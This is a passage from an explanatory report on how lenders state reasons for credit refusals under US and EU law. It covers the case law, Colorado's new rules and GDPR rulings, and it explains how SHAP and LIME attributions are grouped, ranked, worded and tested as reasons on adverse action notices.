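| Reasons must be specific and principal | ECOA and Regulation B | In force |
| Reasons must be accurate, with no principal reason left out | Official commentary | In force |
| Ticking the closest reason on a sample form isn't enough if it is wrong | Regulation B, Appendix C | In force |
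| A model's complexity is no excuse | Circular 2022-03 | Withdrawn |
| Lenders must be able to validate post hoc explanations | Circular 2022-03, footnote | Withdrawn |
| "Insufficient income" is probably unlawful if the real reason was profession | Circular 2023-03 | Withdrawn |

The last three statements are still reasonable readings of the first three. Regulation B has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't identify its principal reasons can't comply with it. But a lender can now defend borderline wording without having to account for an official example. It also has less guidance on how much validation is enough, which FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) describes as still debated.

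The official commentary carries more legal weight than the circulars did. ECOA protects a lender from liability if it follows an official interpretation in good faith, while the circulars were general statements of policy that created no legal duties.

### Enforcement over inaccurate reasons

Lenders were responsible for giving accurate reasons long before machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a car-finance company had told an applicant that his credit references were insufficient, a phrase from the regulator's sample checklist, when its real concern was closer to his short credit history. A federal appeals court ruled that it was inappropriate to rely on the checklist in this way. The CFPB's later advice against simply choosing the closest listed reason closely resembles this ruling.

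The clearest recent case involved decisions by staff rather than an algorithm. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million in penalties and compensation for discriminating against credit-card applicants whom staff identified as Armenian American, partly by their surnames. According to the agency, employees gave these applicants false reasons for the refusals to hide the discrimination. No applicant could have discovered the pattern from a single letter. The case shows that the duty to give reasons can help to prove discrimination but is a weak deterrent when a lender is willing to lie.

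The main example for automated lending is a July 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and the student-loan company Earnest, which agreed to pay $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for unfair outcomes, that its practices put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of harm, and that its adverse action notices gave inaccurate reasons. Because the case was settled, no court decided how accurate the stated reasons for an algorithm's decision have to be.

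Federal enforcement may now be less likely, because the CFPB said in its withdrawal notice that it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. But the Federal Trade Commission, the banking regulators and state attorneys general also have powers in this area, and applicants can sue under ECOA themselves. To sue, an applicant must first suspect that the lender's stated reasons are wrong, which is hard without seeing the model.

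### Colorado's law on automated decisions

From 1 January 2027, lenders that use automated systems to decide on credit for people in Colorado will have further duties under a law that replaces the state's broad 2024 AI law, which never took effect. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law relies mainly on disclosure and drops the old one's requirements for risk programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

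The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, prediction or recommendation, if the output materially influences an important decision. Lending is one of the areas it lists. The definition doesn't require machine learning, so it appears to include an ordinary scorecard as well as a gradient-boosted model. A decision involving a human underwriter is still covered if the score affected the outcome.

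Before using such a system, a lender has to tell people about it, which it can do with a prominent public notice. After a refusal, it has 30 days to provide

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played in it,
- a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and
- an explanation of the applicant's rights to correct data and ask for a human review.

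This list doesn't include the reasons for the refusal. An applicant in Colorado will still get those from the federal notice, and the state disclosure will add information about the system and a way to challenge the result.

The right to a human review is the bigger change for US applicants. The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision, and must look at the relevant evidence rather than simply defer to the system. They also need enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output, so the lender will need usable explanations for its own staff. But the lender only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correct data covers facts, such as a wrongly recorded late payment, but not opinions, predictions or scores.

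Lenders can combine the state and federal notices, but a federal notice satisfies the Colorado law only if it also contains what that law requires. Today's standard letter probably needs additions. The attorney general's August 2026 draft rules set specific standards for when a federal notice would satisfy the law. The American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' trade group, welcomed that change. Colorado has since adopted its rules. They also cover loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company can decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

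A lender can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant that it is withholding something. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation first. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

EU law addresses credit refusals mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers all kinds of personal data. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

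Article 22 has broad exceptions. A lender can automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant put their side of the case, contest the decision and have a person intervene.

Article 15 gives people access to their data and any available information about where it came from. For decisions covered by Article 22, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The lender normally has a month to respond. For years, lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information" meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result, and about who owed it when one company calculated a score and another used it. Two rulings by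 the EU's Court of Justice have settled much of this.

The first, *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), dates from December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA provided the score and a broad outline of its method but refused to disclose the weights, which it considered a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

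The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, the German court had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, because the applicant would then have to ask the lender about the logic of the score, and the lender usually wouldn't know it.

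The ruling makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The court didn't specify how much influence a score must have on the decision for Article 22 to apply. A bank whose underwriters often overrule the score would have a better case that Article 22 doesn't apply than one whose underwriters almost never do.

The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), followed on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated that the customer might not pay. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach that result. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step in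 the calculation.

The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. That resembles a counterfactual explanation more than a list of reasons. A US lender can write only "credit utilization", but an EU lender that did the same would probably not have explained how it used the data.

The court also held that a company can't refuse to explain a decision just because it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the applicant's rights against the company's and decides how much to disclose. Austria had a rule that generally denied access when it would expose a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. Applicants still have no automatic right to the model itself,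 and a decision from an authority may take much longer than most people are willing to wait for a loan.

### Newer EU rules on AI and consumer credit

Two newer laws give EU applicants rights even when the decision isn't fully automated.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies from 20 November 2026, through each country's national law. It covers most consumer loans and credit cards up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Under Article 18, a lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant without delay. If the lender used automated processing to assess the applicant, it must also tell them that it did so, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how they can contest the result.

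The applicant can then ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the refusal. These rights under Article 18 apply whenever the assessment involved automated processing, so the applicant doesn't have to prove that the score was decisive. The lender can still refuse the loan after a review.

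The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Under Article 86, a person subject to a decision based on such a system can ask the lender for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may add little to the directive for ordinary consumer credit but could matter more for mortgages.

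The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The original AI Act set it at 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal would not postpone Article 86 itself, but it would postpone the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, which could delay the right in practice.

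### The same refusal in the US and the EU

Suppose the applicant with 90% utilization and three late payments applies online for a credit card, and a gradient-boosted model refuses the application within seconds, using a credit bureau's file and score. The applicant would have these rights in a US state without a law like Colorado's, and in an EU country that has implemented the directive:

| | United States | European Union |
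|---|---|---|
| Sent without a request | Principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them; the bureau's name; the score and its key factors | The refusal; the fact that the assessment was automated; how to contest it |
| Reasons for the refusal | Short phrases, such as "credit utilization" and "late payments" | Usually only on request, as part of an explanation |
| How the data affected the result | No right to know | Yes, on request |
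| Errors in the data | Free bureau report and a right to dispute it | Access to the data and a right to have it corrected |
| Review by a person | No general right | Yes, on request |
| Trade secrets | Can't justify leaving out a principal reason | An authority or court decides what to disclose |

The US applicant would probably learn more from the first letter. They would know that card use and late payments were the main problems and which bureau to contact if the late payments weren't theirs. But they might not learn that paying down the card would also remove the extra risk from the combination of the two, and they couldn't make the lender explain further.

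The EU applicant might at first receive only a refusal and a description of their rights. If they exercised those rights, the lender would have to explain how it had used their payment record and card balance, perhaps by saying how much lower the balance would have had to be. They could also point out that one late payment was the bank's mistake and ask an employee to reconsider the application. An applicant who didn't write back might never learn about the late payments.

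## How feature contributions become the reasons on a notice

The US applicant in the last example received two phrases, "credit utilization" and "late payments". They come from a calculation that gives a number to every feature in the model. A model with 300 features produces 300 contributions for each refusal, some adverse and some favourable, but a notice has room for only about four reasons. FinRegLab's 2026 framework describes how banks get from the numbers to the phrases. Practices differ, but the procedure usually looks something like this:

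1. Choose a reference group to compare the applicant with.
2. Calculate how much each feature contributes to the difference in score.
3. Assign each feature to a reason code and add up the contributions within each code.
4. Rank the codes and keep the four or five most adverse.
5. Add any reasons that came from a policy rule or an underwriter.
6. Put the reasons into words.

The lender settles most of this while developing the model, tests it on sample applicants, and then has software repeat it for every refusal. Step 2 requires fairly little judgement once the lender has chosen a method, but the other steps require a lot.

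### Choosing whom to compare the applicant with

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B gives two benchmarks for lenders that use a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the minimum passing score, or with the average among all applicants. The principal reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average. The lender can also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. FinRegLab reports that some lenders instead measure how far the applicant falls below the maximum score available.

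These comparisons can produce different reasons. The next table uses the invented scorecard from the first section, with its cutoff of 120 points, and adds invented averages.

| Feature | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credit limit in use | 15 | 25 | 40 | 60 |
| Late payments in the past year | 20 | 42 | 38 | 55 |
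| Age of oldest account | 25 | 27 | 33 | 45 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 30 | 28 | 29 | 40 |
| **Total** | **90** | **122** | **140** | **200** |

Compared with people just above the cutoff, the applicant loses the most points on late payments (22) and loses 10 on card use. Compared with all applicants, the applicant loses the most on card use (25) and loses 18 on late payments. Card use also comes first when the lender measures from the maximum, but that method adds recent credit applications as a fourth reason, even though the applicant did slightly better on them than either group.

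A lender that measures from the maximum doesn't have to recalculate anything when it moves the cutoff. But this method treats every value that scores below the maximum as a fault, and it favours the factors with the most points available. It isn't clear whether such a method would count as "substantially similar". In this example, even the two official benchmarks give different leading reasons.

The commentary assumes a system in which each factor has its own points. Gradient-boosted trees have no such points, so lenders use Shapley values and choose a similar reference group. By default, many SHAP tools compare the applicant with a random sample of the development data. According to FinRegLab, many lenders use approved applicants instead, because the notice has to explain why the applicant wasn't approved. Others use everyone who applied.

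"Approved applicants" still covers a wide range of profiles. Nair and colleagues describe a common practice of setting every feature at or near its most favourable value, and suggest that a percentile such as the median would be more reasonable. They also consider using the nearest point at which the model would approve the applicant. This would show the applicant the smallest changes needed, but the model's boundary between approval and refusal is only an estimate. A lender might also struggle to explain to customers why it compared each of them with a different profile.

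Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the cutoff. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one of the official benchmarks uses people who only just passed. Applicants also need to learn where they fell short of qualifying rather than where they fell short of an ideal customer. This is a good argument, because a notice based on a very safe reference profile can list weaknesses that many approved customers share.

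However, there may be few people near the cutoff. When Sudjianto and Burakov selected references from real home-equity records, only 45 to 76 of roughly 940 people fell in their narrow band of passing scores. The group also changes with the model. When they refitted the model in their simulation with two other gradient-boosting libraries, keeping the approval rate the same, only 78% to 87% of the original references still passed. A lender that uses this kind of reference therefore has to redraw the group whenever it retrains the model or moves the cutoff. It should also set the selection rule in advance, since choosing similar people instead of random ones changed the leading reason for about a third of the simulated refusals.

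### Grouping features under reason codes

Lenders assign each feature to one reason code, with very rare exceptions, but several features can share a code. FinRegLab gives an example of a refused applicant with these leading contributions:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, past 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
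| Late payments on store cards, past 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on bank cards, past 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on store cards, past 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Utilization today | 101% | 0.10 | Utilization |
| Average utilization, past six months | 99% | 0.10 | Utilization |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances |
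| Bankruptcies in the past five years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |

If the lender took the top four features, all four reasons would be about late card payments. The applicant wouldn't find out that the bankruptcy had counted, and so would have no reason to check whether it was recorded correctly. If the lender instead adds up the contributions within each code, the totals are 0.7 for delinquencies, 0.2 for utilization, and 0.1 each for unsecured balances and bankruptcy, and all four fit on the notice.

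With the same model and applicant, the lender could have grouped the features differently and produced a different notice. If bank cards and store cards had separate codes, each would total 0.35 and utilization would come third with 0.2. Unsecured balances and bankruptcy would then tie for the last place on the notice. If the lender instead merged utilization and unsecured balances into "level of debt", that group would total 0.3 and the notice would have only three reasons.

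Lenders often start grouping features by looking at how their developers built them. For example, the average, highest and lowest card balances all describe the same thing, so they could naturally share one code. Some lenders also look for correlated features, but FinRegLab says that correlation alone doesn't justify a group. For instance, income and the age of the oldest account may rise together, but an applicant would have to check them in different records. Other lenders start with the level of detail they think an applicant needs and choose groups to match.

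If a group is too broad, the applicant above may not be able to tell whether the problem is in the bank-card record or the store-card record. Contributions within a group can also cancel out. If one balance feature adds 0.6 to the risk and another subtracts 0.5, their code totals only 0.1 and may drop off the notice, even if the first balance is wrong. A broad group can also hide a strange feature under an ordinary label, which is especially concerning if the feature is a proxy for race or sex. Developers and validators should therefore work from the ungrouped contributions.

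Even when features are grouped sensibly, the group's contribution may not show which feature to name as the reason. In Sudjianto and Burakov's revolving-credit block, for example, a high contribution could mean a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit. The applicant with a $30,809 limit from the earlier section had about twice the average balance of the similar references, $16,229 against $8,089, but nearly the same limit. This suggests "utilization" as the reason, but someone had to examine the underlying figures to identify it.

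Choices made before training matter too. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that sorting a feature's values into ranges can make the feature look more or less important. Two lenders with the same raw data might therefore rank the same reasons differently because one used age in years and the other used age bands.

### Adding contributions or switching a group together

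Most lenders calculate a contribution for each feature, then add up the contributions within a group. FinRegLab considers this valid for Shapley values, but not necessarily for other methods. However, the total can differ from the contribution measured by switching the whole group at once.

A variation on the invented model shows how this could change the leading reason. Suppose the model has two measures of late payment, each with a weight of 0.4, and adds 2 extra points only if utilization exceeds 80% and both measures are at least 2. The applicant meets all three conditions and the typical approved profile meets none. Without the extra points, utilization contributes 2.4 and late payments contribute 2.0.

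| Treatment of the late-payment measures | Utilization | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated separately, then added | 2.4 + 0.67 = 3.07 | 2.0 + 1.33 = **3.33** |
| Switched together as one group | 2.4 + 1 = **3.4** | 2.0 + 1 = 3.0 |

When the lender calculates each feature's contribution separately, the extra points are divided among three features, two of which concern late payments. When it switches the two late-payment measures together, the points are divided between two groups. Adding up separate contributions can therefore give a concept more weight just because the developers measured it in more ways.

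Some lenders have begun using Owen values, a version of Shapley values designed for groups of features. The method divides the gap among the groups, then divides each group's share among its features. The group totals are the same as those from switching whole groups, but validators can still see each feature's contribution.

### The Wells Fargo method

The baseline Shapley method that Nair and colleagues developed at Wells Fargo also lets the lender switch related features as a group. The groups with the largest contributions become the reasons on the notice. The bank later applied for a patent on the method.

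In a simulated example, the team grouped ten features into five categories: balances, length of credit history, utilization, late payments and credit inquiries. For the applicant with a predicted default probability of 29.4%, credit history accounted for 59% of the gap and inquiries for 36%. No other category exceeded 4%, so this applicant's notice would need only two reasons.

Grouping the inquiry features made their role easier to see. The applicant had three inquiries in the past 12 months and four credit-card inquiries in the past 24 months, while the reference profile had none. Separately, the 12-month count contributed 1.01 to the log odds and the 24-month count only 0.19. Nair and colleagues suspected that the correlation between the two counts might explain the low figure. As a group, the counts contributed 1.17, close to the 1.20 sum of their separate contributions.

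The two ways of grouping also gave similar results for the second applicant's late payments (4.48 when switched together and 4.55 when added up). The difference was larger for balances (−0.33 when switched together and −0.17 when added up), but it didn't change the reasons. It isn't known how often the choice of grouping would change the reasons on a real lender's model.

### When two factors raise the risk together

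A more serious objection is to the ranking itself. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with four problems. A short credit history and high utilization add 4 to the log odds of default, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The Wells Fargo method splits the joint effect equally, so credit history and utilization get 2 each and rank below both delinquency and inquiries.

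| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice limited to two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would remove the whole joint effect and help the applicant more than correcting anything on the notice. If the credit bureau had misreported the utilization, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

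Shanklin and colleagues reject ranking factors by the last column as a general rule. In their counterexample, a penalty applies if *either* of two factors is adverse. Suppose the penalty is again 4 and both factors are adverse. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place because the other is still adverse, so each would have a value of zero in the last column. The ranking would leave both factors off the notice, even though together they add 4 to the log odds.

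The Shapley contributions are 2 and 2 in both cases, but the applicant needs different advice in each. Fixing one problem is enough if the penalty requires both, whereas the applicant has to fix both if either one triggers it. A notice that lists only the names of the factors can't convey this difference, however the lender ranks them.

US law doesn't settle which ranking to use, because the commentary doesn't include a method for ranking factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender needs to justify ranking reasons by their share of the gap, and that the mathematical properties of Shapley values aren't enough to justify it.

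The problem is smaller on a notice with four reasons, which would list all four factors in this example. It matters most for people with many adverse factors, because a joint effect can leave several of them off the notice. A lender could look for such cases by calculating combined effects separately, as Lundberg and colleagues' method allows, and then make sure the notice includes at least one factor from each large combination.

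### Reasons from outside the model

A reason that comes from a policy rule, such as one against recent bankruptcies, has no feature contribution to rank it by. The lender has to list it even if the model gave that factor little weight.

Borderline applications that an underwriter refuses are harder to handle, because the reasons come from both the model and the underwriter's review. An underwriter's doubts about someone's job have no Shapley value, so the lender can't compare them directly with the model's reasons. The lender needs its own rule for dividing the four places on the notice between the two sources, such as two for each.

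The lender also doesn't have to fill every space for a reason on the notice. If only two codes have adverse totals, a third reason would name something that helped the applicant or made no difference.

### Wording the reasons

The reason stated on a notice can be wrong even when the feature's contribution was calculated correctly. Suppose a model predicts the lowest risk for people who use a moderate share of their available credit. "Credit usage too high" would then be false for an applicant whose low usage raised their predicted risk. The neutral phrase "credit usage" would be accurate and legally sufficient, but this applicant might well assume their usage was too high and reduce it further.

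Lenders have several ways to deal with this, including monotonic constraints. Nair and colleagues constrained six of their ten features and argue that credit models should generally have such constraints wherever lenders expect risk to move in one direction as a feature's value rises. In their test, the constraints did not reduce accuracy. The constrained neural network had an AUC of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for the unconstrained one. But FinRegLab warns that a constraint could make predictions worse where both low and high values really are risky. In that case, developers can instead create separate features for the two ends of the range, each with its own phrase on the notice.

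Another approach is to choose the phrase for each applicant. *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, from the US online lender Upstart, describes a "directionality score" that measures how well an applicant's values fit a phrase such as "balances too high". If the applicant's balances are low, the software picks a different phrase. Upstart doesn't report how often this gives the right result.

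Checking the applicant's values may not be enough when features interact. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the applicant with the $30,809 limit had an oldest account of 294 months, or more than 24 years. When this applicant was compared with the random references, whose oldest accounts averaged 81 months, the age of the credit file made the second-largest adverse contribution, at 0.40. This happened because they had built the data so that people with heavy card use are safer if their files are young. Giving "credit history too short" as the reason would be false for this applicant, while "credit history too long" would describe the model correctly but baffle almost anyone. The pattern isn't evidence about real borrowers, but a complex model could learn something similarly odd, and developers should investigate any such pattern before an applicant receives it as a reason.

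Missing information needs its own wording. If an applicant chose not to state their savings, "current savings and investments" would wrongly suggest that the lender had seen the figure and found it too low. Upstart instead refers to a "lack of information" about savings and investments. This may be more accurate, but it seems to conflict with the CFPB's commentary, under which a lender with enough data to decide can't give missing information as the reason for refusal. A lender might argue that its model scored the absence of the figure as a factor in its own right, which the commentary doesn't cover.

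Ratios can be confusing as well. An "unacceptable debt-to-income ratio" could result from high debts or a low income, and the two figures often come from different sources. FinRegLab suggests saying which one mattered more. Some lenders avoid the problem by leaving such ratios out of the model. FinRegLab also recommends replacing technical terms, such as "high credit utilization", with plain sentences, such as "You are using too much of your available credit". That sentence is clearer, but it also commits the lender to saying that the applicant's use of credit is too high, so it has to be true of everyone who receives it.

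Lenders rarely test their wording on customers. Some have asked the CFPB to extend its short list of sample reasons, while others worry that a standard list would discourage them from using new kinds of data. Upstart has worked on using a large language model to draft phrases for groups of features, with a person reviewing each one. This could save time when there are hundreds of features, but the reviewer needs to check that each phrase matches the model's behaviour and is easy to read.

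### Testing a reason by substitution

Before sending any notices, a lender can test whether the reasons match what the model does. FinRegLab describes a procedure adapted from its study with Blattner and Spiess. The tester takes a refused applicant from the sample data and picks one of the reasons for the refusal. They replace the values of every feature under that reason code with those of one of the best applicants, chosen at random, then score the altered application. The predicted risk should fall, and the reason should drop down the list or disappear. The tester repeats this with several good applicants and averages the results, then does the same for the other reasons and for many more refusals.

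Replacing the whole group matters because changing one measure of late payment would leave the others unchanged. Taking all the values from one real person also keeps related figures consistent, as long as they belong to the same group.

In the earlier example, the tester replaces the four late-payment features with those of someone who has never paid late. Delinquency disappears from the list, leaving utilization at 0.23, unsecured balances at 0.12 and bankruptcy at 0.11. The listed contributions now add up to 0.46, down from 1.1. If nothing else changed, the score improved by 0.64, slightly less than the 0.7 attributed to delinquency. A small difference is normal when features interact.

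An improvement in the score is a fairly weak test by itself, because replacing part of a refused applicant's file with values from an excellent applicant's will usually raise the score, even if the lender picked the wrong part. FinRegLab therefore also suggests making substitutions for reasons left off the notice, which should improve the score less, on average, than substitutions for the listed reasons. A lender whose reasons come from a comparison with barely approved applicants should probably take the substitute values from that group too, since otherwise the test compares the refused applicant with a different kind of customer.

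The test's results can also conflict with a correct attribution. FinRegLab partly acknowledges this when it says that the method doesn't provide perfect ground truth. In Shanklin and colleagues' main example, replacing the unlisted utilization would lower the log odds by 4, more than replacing either listed reason would, which would alert the lender to a joint effect. In their counterexample, replacing one factor would change nothing, and the tester might wrongly conclude that the factor had played no part in the refusal.

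Substituting both factors at once helps to tell these cases apart. This lowers the log odds by 4 in both examples. Substituting only one factor has the same effect if the penalty requires both problems, but no effect if either problem is enough to trigger it. Testing every pair would be slow with dozens of reason codes, so a lender could test pairs only for refusals in which a single substitution gave a surprising result.

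## Whether the stated reasons are accurate, and the case for simpler models

A lender can group, rank and word its reasons carefully and still get them wrong if the attributions don't reflect what the model did. Tests on real credit data suggest the better attribution methods select features that matter to a refusal. But good methods often select different features for the same refusal, and nobody has a list of true reasons to check them against.

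Some researchers conclude that lenders should use models simple enough to read directly. This often costs little accuracy, but some of the difficulties remain.

### Testing the reasons for 3,000 refusals

The most thorough public test is the adverse-action experiment that Blattner and Spiess ran with FinRegLab. They used US credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. An applicant counted as defaulting if they had a serious card delinquency, a written-off card debt or a bankruptcy within two years of opening the account. The XGBoost model and the larger neural network used 652 features, and the logistic regression used 44 of these, chosen by software.

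The cutoff for refusal was a predicted default probability of 10%. The researchers randomly selected 3,000 of the people XGBoost refused. Five technology companies then named the four features that contributed most to each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source tools. They didn't turn the features into reason codes, partly because the bureau had hidden some of the feature names.

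Four of the nine tools ranked features by their raw SHAP values, so they named the features that raised the predicted risk most. Two ranked features by the size of the SHAP value and ignored its sign. These tools could give a spotless payment record as a reason for refusal because it had a large effect on the score. The other three used LIME.

Since nobody knew the true reasons, Blattner and Spiess tested the lists indirectly. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for another applicant whose values on the four named features were closest to the refused applicant's. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to three late payments, a nearly full card, a bankruptcy and five credit inquiries. If the model approves another applicant with the same four problems, the tool must have left out something important.

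The perturbation test moved the four named features in a favourable direction, left the rest of the file unchanged and rescored the applicant. If the tool chose those features well, the predicted risk should fall more than it would after changing four random features.

| Model | How the tool chose the four features | Neighbours approved (lower is better) | Applicants approved after the change (higher is better) | Change in predicted default probability |
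|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models | Raw SHAP | 4% | 13% | −4 points |
| | LIME | 28% | 3% | +1 point |
| | At random | 33% | 2% | 0 |
| Logistic regression | Raw SHAP | 9% | 9% | −7 points |
| | LIME | 18% | 16% | −12 points |
| | At random | 27% | 2% | +1 point |

On the complex models, raw SHAP was clearly the best choice, as even the weakest of the four raw SHAP tools let only 6% of neighbours through. The two SHAP tools that ignored the sign let through about a fifth, so a lender can calculate SHAP values correctly and still lose much of their accuracy by ignoring the sign when ranking them. This may have hurt LIME too, since two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, but even the best LIME tool let through 20%.

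Raw SHAP also did better than chance in every perturbation test on the complex models, and better than changing the four features most closely correlated with the named ones. Still, 87% of the applicants remained above the cutoff. The reasons could still be accurate, because in a model with hundreds of features, changing one measure of late payment leaves many others in the file. Many applicants may also have started far above the cutoff. A neighbour who matches on one measure of late payment will probably match on the others too, which helps to explain why the nearest-neighbour results look so much stronger.

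On the logistic regression, raw SHAP did better at finding neighbours whom the model would also refuse, while LIME did better at finding features that lowered the risk when changed. LIME fits a straight-line formula, which suits a logistic regression much better than a model full of jumps and interactions. The results for the two kinds of model aren't strictly comparable, though, because the 3,000 refusals came from XGBoost, and the logistic regression might have approved some of those people.

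### What the experiment leaves uncertain

The biggest limitation is that the true reasons aren't known. The experiment can show that one tool does better than another, or better than chance, but it can't show that the four named features were the four most important.

Each test also has a weakness. A tool can score well on the nearest-neighbour test by naming a feature that the model never uses. If a model uses late payments on bank cards and a tool names late payments on store cards, most of the neighbours will have both problems and the model will refuse them. The perturbation test would expose this mistake, because changing an unused feature does not affect the model's output. But it undervalues a correct reason if the model measures the same problem in several ways. Raw SHAP did well in both tests on the complex models, which is more convincing than success in only one.

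As in the fairness tests, the models were less polished than a real lender's. The experiment also examined only individual features, so it did not measure the errors that lenders introduce when they group features and put the reasons into words.

### How often good methods disagree

Blattner and Spiess also compared the lists that different tools produced for the same applicant and model. The next table shows the average number of reasons, out of four, that two tools had in common. In the last column, two features count as the same if they belong to the same category, such as credit utilization or severe delinquency.

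| Model and type of tool | Same feature | Same category |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, raw SHAP | 2.38 | 2.71 |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 1.14 | 2.64 |
| Complex models, raw SHAP | 1.79 | 2.25 |
| Complex models, LIME | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Blattner and Spiess conclude that much of the disagreement between the accurate tools disappears once related features are treated as equivalent. These figures support that conclusion only weakly for refusal reasons on complex models, where grouping related features raised the overlap only from 1.79 to 2.25. A coarser grouping by type of loan raised it to 3.10, but with only four categories, some overlap between two lists is almost inevitable. Two good tools could therefore produce notices for the same refusal in which nearly half the reasons differ.

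Krishna and colleagues called this the "disagreement problem" in 2022. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. LIME estimates how the score changes when the applicant's data change slightly, while SHAP divides the gap between the applicant's score and a reference group's average score among the features. Tools that use the same method can also differ in their reference groups or in the features they allow. One company in the experiment considered only continuous features whose effect always runs in one direction.

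The raw SHAP tools agreed on only 2.38 of the four reasons for the logistic regression, even though anyone can read that model's weights. The model's complexity can't explain the differences, so they must come from how each company set up its tool.

A more recent comparison on credit-risk data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), looked at which features mattered most overall. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them very differently. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, came eleventh under SHAP. The rankings differed much less across five models than between SHAP and LIME.

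The reasons for individual refusals vary more from model to model. When Blattner and Spiess applied the same raw SHAP tools to XGBoost and the larger neural network, only 30% of the reasons for a given applicant matched. Some of this variation is legitimate, because two models can be about equally accurate and still rely on different features. Two lenders may therefore give the same applicant different reasons for refusal, and both notices may be accurate.

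### Explanations that change too easily

An explanation is unstable if it changes a lot after a small change in the applicant's data, the training sample or the random numbers the software uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that LIME can be unstable because it generates its artificial applicants at random. Running it twice on the same refusal can therefore give two different explanations.

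*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of explanations for four tree-based models on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers. LIME's scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, where higher means more stable, and were generally lower than SHAP's. Explanations of the random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, were more stable than those of the three gradient-boosted models.

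SHAP can be unstable too. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) tested LIME and SHAP on a neural network trained on home-equity credit data, and both scored below 0.50, the study's threshold for high instability. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, scored much higher on the same network. These results may not apply to gradient-boosted trees, where TreeSHAP can calculate contributions exactly for a given reference group.

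Checking that SHAP contributions add up to the score won't reveal instability, because they add up by construction whether or not the explanation is stable. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports this check for 3,240 SHAP explanations, with a largest error of about two parts in ten quadrillion.

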